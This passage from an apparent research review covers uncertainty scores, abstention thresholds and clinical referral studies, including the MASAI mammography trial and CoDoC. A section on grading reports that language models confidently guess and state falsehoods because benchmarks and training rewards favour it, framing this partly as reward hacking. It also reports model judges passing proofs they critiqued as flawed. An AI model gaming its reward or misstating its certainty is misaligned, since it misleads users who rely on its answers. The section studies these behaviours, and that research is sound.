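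One plausible reason is that blur and noise remove information, which tends to make a network less confident as well as less accurate. Differences in how a hospital prepares or scans its slides may change their appearance without removing information, and the network may misread them with high confidence. Corruption benchmarks also give each type and severity a fixed weight, whereas real images have their own mix of problems.

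Real shifts are also limited as test cases. The tissue dataset has only one unseen hospital in its test set, and another hospital could give a different ranking of methods. Results on this dataset also varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs.

### Adding distance to the logits

Heng and Soh kept each classifier fixed and changed only the score, so any difference in results came from how the scores ranked the predictions. Their image tests used ImageNet and several variants, including sketches, household objects in unusual positions and corrupted photographs. They compared softmax response with the logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits. They also tested their own scores, which are based on distances to correctly and incorrectly classified training examples, both alone and added to the margin.

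The next table gives normalized AURC, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. CLIP matches images with text, and EVA is a large image classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The last column is for a smaller text classifier on product reviews.

| Score | CLIP, average of seven tests | EVA, average of four tests | Reviews under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
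| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.401 |

On its own, distance from the training data ranked errors worse than softmax response. Comparing the distances to correctly and incorrectly classified examples worked much better on images, and adding the margin improved the result further. But the margin alone, which needs no training examples, achieved more than 80% of the best combination's improvement over softmax response on both image models. On the reviews, the margin was slightly worse than softmax response, and the best combination, Δ-MDS plus softmax response, only reduced the area from 0.401 to 0.387.

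Part of the margin's advantage may come from weak softmax baselines. On ordinary ImageNet images, CLIP's softmax response and its highest logit had the same normalized area, 0.542. This could happen if the softmax was so flat that its highest value mostly followed the highest logit, in which case a suitable temperature would have given a stronger baseline. Rounding can also hurt softmax response. Jaeger and colleagues found that calculating a vision transformer's softmax in 32-bit instead of 64-bit precision lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.949 to 0.859, because rounding many confidences to exactly 1 created ties, which the logit margin avoids.

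The test sets combined ordinary and shifted images. This design is appropriate for a hospital that receives scans from both old and new machines, but a score can do well just by ranking clear images above corrupted ones. For CLIP with softmax response, the normalized area fell from 0.542 on ordinary images to 0.328 when Heng and Soh added heavily corrupted ones. This drop does not mean softmax response ranked the corrupted images well among themselves.

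The choice of classifier also mattered. On the four tests used for both models, EVA with plain softmax response had a lower AURC (0.054) than CLIP with its best score (0.064). Adding distances to EVA's margin reduced its AURC to 0.039.

A score can also use a second model. Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, check whether a classifier and a large pretrained model place the same training images closest to a new image. They adjust the softmax temperature for each input according to how much the two models agree, and report better error detection on both familiar and shifted data. This may catch mistakes that cannot be detected from the classifier's own features, if the pretrained model does not make the same mistakes.

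### Videos with missing frames

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) reduced the amount of visual evidence rather than changing its appearance. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older vision-language model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 frames per video and then from six. It also stated its confidence in each answer.

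When the number of frames was cut by two thirds, to six, mean confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. The error rate also rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so many questions were evidently still answerable from six frames. Confidence should follow the probability of being right, and overconfidence hardly grew: mean confidence exceeded accuracy by about 7 percentage points with the full set of frames and about 8 with six. The small drop in confidence is therefore weak evidence for Ortiz's conclusion that the model fails to detect when it lacks evidence.

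The results were similar with a fixed threshold. At a confidence threshold of 0.71, coverage dropped from 63.7% to 53.7%, while selective risk stayed at about 9%. Abstaining more often on harder inputs is right for a user with a fixed penalty for abstaining. However, the accepted answers included only about 18 errors before the shift and 15 after it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in risk. In Ortiz's own example of overconfidence, the model's wrong answer about two dogs had a confidence of 0.70, so this threshold would narrowly reject it.

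A second test supports Ortiz's conclusion better. Ortiz asked the model for a single letter and used that letter's probability as the confidence. With frames from only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. With frames from only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and mean confidence was 0.872. The difference between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled in both cases.

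Heavier image compression, by contrast, raised the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. An input can look worse without losing much of the information needed for the task.

### Failure detection in robot policies

A robot policy turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and many policies don't output probabilities for those movements. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) instead make small random changes to a policy's weights and measure how much the planned movements disagree. An alarm based on this disagreement could tell the robot to stop and ask for help.

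They compared this score with two novelty detectors fitted to successful runs under familiar conditions. One, PCA-KMeans, measures the distance to clusters of familiar features. The other, RND, trains a network to imitate a fixed random network and uses the imitation error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Two more scores measure how much the movements vary when the policy draws several samples with its weights unchanged.

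The simulation had 6,000 runs over 12 shifts in object position, surroundings or object appearance. In the real-world test, a robot trained with a green cup tried to pick up a black one 50 times and failed 20 times. For each test, the table gives AUROC followed by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm.

| Score | Simulation | Real robot |
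|---|---|---|
| Disagreement under perturbation | 0.866 / 0.760 | 0.862 / 0.825 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 / 0.706 | 0.716 / 0.725 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 / 0.712 | 0.803 / 0.800 |
| RND | 0.736 / 0.630 | 0.948 / 0.908 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.625 / 0.568 | 0.822 / 0.733 |

Disagreement did best on average in simulation, but RND did best on the real robot. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may coincide more closely when there is only one task. In the simulation, a robot could often succeed in an unfamiliar scene, so novelty was a less reliable sign of failure.

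Lee and Har describe disagreement under perturbation as epistemic and variation between samples as mainly aleatoric. Disagreement had a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled movements on all 12 shifts, but a lower AUROC than the entropy of sampled positions on six. The advantage of disagreement therefore depends on how one summarizes the samples. The experiment did not test a total that combines the two kinds of uncertainty.

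Lee and Har set each alarm threshold using successful runs under familiar conditions and left it unchanged after the shift, so comparing AUROC with balanced accuracy can distinguish a poor ranking from a poor threshold. In one test with changed surroundings, PCA-KMeans ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.948, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.682 because the old threshold either missed more than 60% of the failures or raised alarms on more than 60% of the successes. In another test, where objects moved, its AUROC was 0.369, which is worse than chance, so no threshold that raised alarms for high novelty could have worked well.

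Disagreement under perturbation needs no extra training, but users have to choose the size of the random changes. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where a setting of 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.400 under familiar conditions. Lee and Har used 10 failed runs and 20 successful ones to choose the real-robot setting, whereas the novelty detectors needed only successful runs.

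## Experiments on abstention in language models

In 2020, many question-answering models selected a span of words from a passage as the answer, using a softmax to give each possible span a probability. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested whether abstaining below a threshold on this probability still worked when some questions were unfamiliar. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of their test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, such as trivia or news.

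At a softmax response of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the other questions. A single threshold applies the same cutoff to both groups. With such a threshold and a target accuracy of 80%, the model could answer 48.2% of the questions. Kamath and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict whether the model was right, using the lengths of the passage and answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other set, but not from the unfamiliar set in the test. The model could then answer 56.1% of the questions, compared with 74.9% if every correct answer were ranked above every wrong one. The random forest had almost no advantage over the softmax response when all the test questions came from one source, so the main problem was the mixture of sources.

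Some answers were wrongly counted as errors. In one sample of 100 confident answers marked wrong, 62 were valid alternatives or differed slightly from the reference answer in which words they included. This problem is worse for current language models, which write free-form answers.

### The probability that an answer is right

Chow's rule requires the probability p that the given answer is correct, and under 0/1 loss the total uncertainty is 1 − p. A language model directly gives only the probability of a particular wording. Asked when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, a model might give "20 July 1969" a probability of 0.4, "July 20, 1969" 0.35 and "on 20 July 1969" 0.15. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.4, but all three state the same date, so the model's probability for that date is 0.9. This is still only the model's own estimate, and it could be just as high for a wrong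 date that the model had learned.

The probability of a wording is a product over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so it tends to fall as answers get longer. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, found that this product was too high on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one token, and too low on longer outputs. Researchers therefore estimate p in other ways:

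- Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
- P(True) is the probability of "True" relative to "False" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct.
- Agreement is the share of other sampled answers that match the given one in meaning.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.
- A trained calibrator, such as Kamath's random forest, learns to predict correctness from features of the question and answer.

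*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared several of these on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and task.

| Estimate | Correctness labels needed | Calibration error | AUROC |
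|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | no | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Average token probability | no | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, recalibrated on agreement | no | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained on agreement | no | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Probe trained on correctness | yes | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | no | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Agreement among 100 samples ranked answers best, but it requires 100 extra answers to each question. To avoid this, Zollo and colleagues sampled only two answers to each calibration question and recorded whether they matched. If 100 questions have a token probability near 0.9 and the two answers match on 70 of them, the method lowers the confidence for such questions to 0.7. After calibration, the model needs to generate only one answer to each question. As with image classifiers, recalibration removed most of the calibration error without improving the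 ranking, while the probe improved both.

This procedure calibrates confidence to agreement among sampled answers, which can differ from correctness. Agreement among 100 samples had a calibration error of 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions, perhaps because models often repeat the same false claim.

A score can also be useful for ranking without being a probability of correctness. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split a scientific claim into necessary conditions and check each against the evidence. Their confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any one condition. If the evidence strongly supports one condition and doesn't address another, the system can output "not enough information" with a confidence of 0.95. That number describes the evidence for the supported condition, so a user can't derive a threshold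 for it from the loss an error would cause.

### A score that rewards abstention

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Multiplying all the scores by 1 − t makes an error worse than a correct answer by 1 and abstaining worse by 1 − t, so this is Chow's rule with a rejection loss of 1 − t.

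### The dispute over right-or-wrong grading

Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. Developers optimize models for benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the error penalty in the questions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. (Their paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

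*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the argument and adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, then abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

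This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't separate them experimentally. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues provide some direct evidence in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). In an early experiment, they trained one version of Qwen3-14B with a reward only for correct answers and another with a penalty for errors. On a test that penalized errors, the first averaged −0.133 points per question and the second 0.034. Training rewards can therefore teach a model to guess, although the experiment doesn't show that benchmarks had this effect on commercial models.

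Other replies concern how much improved grading could help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models aren't good enough at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It reports that AUROC on factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, its confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and its AUROC is 0.79. To get the error rate down to 5% among the answers it gives, the model would have to withhold about 70% of its correct answers.

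Abstention also does little to prevent confident errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that abstaining helps, but notes that calibration alone doesn't correct a false internal picture of the world. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two models and found that they mostly measured expressed uncertainty, giving higher scores to responses such as "I don't know" than to confident wrong answers. None of these replies refutes the point about incentives. A penalty makes abstaining worthwhile when p is low, but the model still has to recognize those cases.

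### Thresholds based on utility

The ACUTE protocol of Subramani and colleagues combines a probe with a threshold set from the user's utilities. Let A be the gain from trusting a correct answer rather than rejecting it, and B the gain from rejecting a wrong answer rather than trusting it. The rule is to trust the answer if its estimated probability of being correct exceeds B/(A + B). With A = 1 and B = 3, the threshold is 0.75, as in the penalty rule.

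The experiments tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using random forests trained on each model's activations. A rule's score is its utility as a share of the utility of perfect decisions, averaged over all thresholds. When half the answers are right, giving every answer the same confidence scores 0.75, so a score near 0.8 is only slightly better than that baseline.

On the MMLU multiple-choice questions, the probe achieved a utility of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for a recalibrated output probability, with the same calibration error. On calls to software tools, utility rose from 0.78 to 0.87 even though the probe's calibration error was higher (0.07 against 0.02, not a statistically significant difference). These probe results are for the best layer in the last third of each network, which may overstate the probe's performance, but a version that combined all the layers achieved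 utilities of 0.81 on MMLU and 0.88 on tool calls.

On summaries of scientific papers, utility improved by at most 0.01. A summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, was at least 0.3. A summary can reverse a finding, for instance by leaving out "not", and still pass this test, so the probe was trained to predict overlap rather than truth.

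### Choosing a threshold or training the model

Terven and colleagues compared thresholding against training on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, without web search. In the thresholding methods, the original model proposed an answer, and a separate step released it if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded t. They estimated this probability either with P(True), recalibrated on 500 labelled questions, or with a learned selector, a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 labelled question-answer pairs to predict correctness.

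The alternative was reinforcement learning, in which the model itself chose whether to answer or write "IDK" and received the penalty-based score as its reward. All training and calibration questions came from TriviaQA. The tests used 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The table averages results for t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, with scores multiplied by 1 − t. Each pair of percentages shows the share of questions answered and the share of those answers marked wrong.

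| Method | TriviaQA | Score | Natural Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told t | 79.4% / 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% / 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% / 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% / 48.5% | −0.023 |
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% / 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% / 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% / 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% / 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% / 43.0% | −0.012 |
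| Always abstain | 0% / – | 0 | 0% / – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. Both methods chose from the same proposed answers, so the gain came entirely from selecting which ones to release. At t = 0.85, calibrated P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector released about 21%, and 11% of those were wrong.

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced guessing, but the model barely learned to respond to t. When t rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the best version's coverage fell by only 2 percentage points, while the selector's fell from about 41% to 21%. This may be because training subtracts from each sample's reward the average reward of the other samples. If the model answers in all eight samples, raising t lowers every reward by the same amount, so the change cancels out. The model can learn directly from the higher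 penalty only if it answers in some samples and abstains in others.

The comparison doesn't show that thresholding is better in general. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and direct correctness labels, while each reinforcement-learning run used 504 questions and a different kind of training. Results also varied widely across the three runs of each version. Reinforcement learning could in principle improve the answers as well as the decision to release them.

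### Transfer between question sets

On Natural Questions, none of the methods scored better than always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 versus 0.648, but its probabilities were too high. At t = 0.85, it released 4.3% of its answers, and 34% of those were marked wrong, more than twice the 15% at which the score breaks even. Recalibrating on labelled Natural Questions data might have corrected this, but Terven and colleagues deliberately kept the TriviaQA calibration.

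Zollo and colleagues saw a similar loss of calibration. When they moved their recalibrated token probabilities from one set of factual questions to another, the calibration error rose from 0.094 to 0.180. On mathematics it rose from 0.045 to 0.140, which was worse than the 0.101 of the raw token probabilities. The probe trained on agreement had lower errors on new question sets, 0.157 for factual questions and 0.095 for mathematics. A threshold with a statistical guarantee would also need new labelled answers.

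Strict marking explains part of the poor result on Natural Questions. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. They later had ChatGPT propose labels for 150 responses, and one person reviewed them. Of the 59 responses that had been marked wrong and could be resolved, 40 were right. The sample was not random, so this proportion can't be extended to the whole test. With the corrected labels, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed, and its score on Natural Questions rose to −0.004, with an interval of −0.015 to 0.006. Full human marking could raise that score above zero.

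### When another model marks the answers

Grading with a language model avoids rejecting an answer for its wording, but the model may accept wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues used a model judge in their 2026 experiment, according to the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*. Checking a short answer against a reference is easier than judging a long argument, but a model can still make mistakes. Terven and colleagues abandoned a model judge that gave the intended verdict on only 44 of 56 difficult test cases.

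*QEDBENCH* (2026) examined model judges on university-level mathematical proofs. Some judges accepted many proofs that human experts rejected, even when asked for a simple pass or fail. In their written critiques, they often identified serious flaws in proofs that they then passed.

Such mistakes change the decision that the score rewards. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and a share a of wrong ones. Answering then has a positive expected score when

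p > (t − a)/(1 − a).

If the judge accepts a = 30% of wrong answers and the threshold is t = 0.75, the model should answer when p, its probability of being right, exceeds about 0.64. If a is above t, the model should always guess. Exact matching raises the threshold instead. If it rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model should answer only when p exceeds 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94. Grading errors shift calibration in the same way, because a calibrator trained on these verdicts predicts whether the judge will accept an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

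A constant a is an optimistic assumption. If the judge and the model learned the same misconception, the judge is most likely to accept the wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Measured selective risk could then be close to zero on answers that are often false. Reviewing only the answers the judge marked wrong would not reveal this, so people also need to check a random sample of those it accepted.

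Long answers are a further difficulty because they can be partly right. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 36%. At a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, the model should withhold the whole biography, although a reader might prefer one that omits the least certain claims.

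## Clinical trials and studies of referral by threshold

The benchmarks on medical images counted a classifier's errors but left out the clinicians who would read the rejected cases. Clinical studies include clinicians, either by changing how they read real patients' cases or by combining a model's scores with decisions they made years earlier.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to a procedure in which a risk score set the number of readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the protocol in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9,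 and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could switch on marks around suspicious areas. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

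| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result therefore rules out an increase above 20%, the limit the investigators had set in advance, but does not establish a reduction.

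The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, that screening found. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further, although chance could hide part of the fall. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round or would never have caused symptoms. Finding them raises the measured sensitivity either way. Earlier treatment may still help some of these women, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and most of those were small.

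### Cancer risk and predictive uncertainty

The trial did not test a reject option, because a radiologist read every examination and the score measured the risk of cancer rather than the probability of a wrong prediction. Under 0/1 loss, an examination with a 95% risk of cancer has the same total uncertainty as one with a 5% risk, but the first would get more attention under the trial's rule.

In screening, the two scores still rank women in nearly the same order, because cancer is rare. Lång and colleagues reported the cancers found at each level of risk among the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group.

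| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Even among the 490 highest-scoring examinations, radiologists found cancer in only 28%. When the risk of cancer is below 50%, "no cancer" is the more probable label, and the probability that this label is wrong equals the risk. In that range, ranking examinations by risk gives the same order as ranking them by total uncertainty.

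The two rankings start to disagree at a lower risk if a missed cancer has a larger loss. With the earlier losses of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the decision is hardest at a risk of 9%, where the expected loss is 0.91. At a risk of 28%, recall is clearly right and the expected loss is 0.72. A threshold on expected loss would therefore send the examination with a 9% risk to a second reader before the one with a 28% risk. Neither ranking is necessarily the best way to assign second readers, because their value depends on how often they would correct the first reader.

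A low score does not rule out cancer. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 23 of 305 interval cancers had the lowest of ten risk scores.

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, and the trial measured the whole workflow, including how radiologists responded to the software. It does not show how much the marks, the visible scores, the recall instruction and the choice of examinations for double reading each contributed to the extra cancers detected. It also does not show whether total uncertainty, or any other score, would have selected better examinations for double reading, because neither group used such an alternative.

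Researchers can make such comparisons with an archive by running several scores on the same images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of a risk score, the version number used in the trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. These figures can't show how many more cancers radiologists would find with the newer version.

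### Referring uncertain retinal images

Some retrospective studies come closer to a reject option. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a network on 35,126 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. They used Monte Carlo dropout, taking the average disease probability as the prediction and its standard deviation as the uncertainty score. They then set aside the most uncertain 10%, 20% or 30% of images for referral.

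The table shows how well the network detected moderate or worse disease in the remaining images. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a diseased image a higher disease probability than a healthy one.

| Test images | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training images (53,576) | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor, an independent collection (1,200) | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

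Referral by the ordinary softmax output did not consistently improve performance. The apparent conflict with the early ImageNet comparison, in which dropout variance did much worse than softmax response, may come from the different measures used. That comparison counted errors among accepted images, while AUROC measures how diseased and healthy images rank against each other. The softmax baseline also came from a single pass with dropout switched off, so it was not the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

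The results on Messidor show that the uncertainty score can remain useful on images from another source. However, the network did better on Messidor even without referral, so the experiment did not test the score under a shift that makes the classifier worse. Because the share of referred images was fixed, the results also do not show whether a threshold set on one collection would refer the same share in another. No clinician read the referred images in the experiment, so the gain applies only to the images that the network kept.

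### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated referral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, using radiologists' decisions from the records of the German screening programme. Their model gave each examination a score between 0 and 1. Examinations below a lower threshold counted as normal, and those above an upper threshold counted as suspicious. For examinations between the two thresholds, the simulation used the radiologist's recorded decision. If a higher score always means a higher probability of cancer, this procedure has the same form as Chow's rule with unequal losses.

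They chose the thresholds on separate validation data. In the main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. The next table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. The cautious version clears fewer examinations and flags more, and the lenient version does the opposite.

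| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main thresholds | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, cautious | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |
| Referral, lenient | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

The model alone did worse than the average radiologist, but with the main thresholds, the model and radiologist together did better than the average radiologist on both measures. A referral system can achieve this because the model has to outperform the radiologist only on the examinations it decides.

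The data included only cancers that the original screening had found, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by construction. If the model cleared a cancer that both readers had also missed, the simulation could not count the error. The study therefore supports using referral to help one reader, but not to replace double reading. Vara, which sells the system, funded the study.

### Learning when the clinician does better

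CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) uses clinicians' past accuracy to decide when to defer to them. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, collected the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each tuning case. At each score, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are right, smoothing over similar scores, and defers where the clinician is right more often. This is the optimal rule for deferring to a fallible expert when the model's score is the only input.

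The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Unlike the German simulation, this test therefore included cancers that the original readers had missed. Another test used 8,981 examinations from a US centre whose patients were new to the model. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

| Test | Clinicians | Model | CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | CoDoC, tuned for specificity |
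|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to one reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US, deferring to one reader | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 91.2 |

With deferral to double reading, the version tuned for specificity slightly outperformed the clinicians in both sensitivity and specificity and reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The version tuned for sensitivity found about 14 more cancers than double reading but raised roughly 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues classed this loss of specificity as "non-inferior" because their test allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points.

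The US test kept the diagnostic model fixed but retuned the deferral rule on 8,783 labelled local examinations. It therefore shows that a hospital can adapt such a rule to new patients, but not whether the old thresholds would have worked. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites revealed a distribution shift that required recalibrating the threshold.

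Dvijotham and colleagues also compared CoDoC with a direct search for the best thresholds, the method used in the German study. The two methods gave nearly identical results when there was plenty of tuning data. CoDoC did better on a US dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds fit the data equally well, and smoothing helps to choose between them.

Deferral did not always help. In a study of 23,954 people in Bangladesh, five commercial systems and a group of radiologists judged from chest X-rays who needed a tuberculosis test. Half the cases were used for tuning and half for testing. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points over three of the systems, without a significant loss of sensitivity, but did not improve on the two strongest. To get an optimistic limit on what any rule using only the score could achieve, Dvijotham and colleagues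 fitted a much more flexible rule directly to the test cases. Even this rule barely improved on the two strongest systems, so referring their uncertain cases would have added work for radiologists with almost no gain in accuracy.

Other information might still identify cases where the clinician is better. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. For one lung condition, this reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with the same F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

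### How referral affects the reader

The German and CoDoC simulations assume that radiologists would read a referred case as they read it in the archive. But the original readers had no sign that a model was uncertain about the case, and they read it among many easy ones. If referral changes their accuracy, the thresholds that performed best in the simulations may not be the best in practice.

Suppose a radiologist notices a sign that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In the AI-supported group of the Swedish interim analysis, a woman with this sign would have a 6% probability of cancer overall, but 44% if her score was 10. A radiologist who knows she scored 10 should therefore be more willing to recall her. But if the software gave her a high score because of the same sign, the radiologist would be counting the evidence twice.

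Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores to shift their judgement, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. Readers recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction, so they did not simply follow the software. The trial had no group that used the same triage with the scores hidden, so it can't isolate the effect of showing them. ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, hid the AI result from radiologists, which protects their independence but withholds information that might help.

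German screening sites later used decision referral in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women, including 260,739 whose examinations were read by at least one radiologist using the software. The software tagged examinations as "normal" when it was confident they were negative, but left the decision to the radiologists. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, the software showed a warning. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the recall rates were similar.

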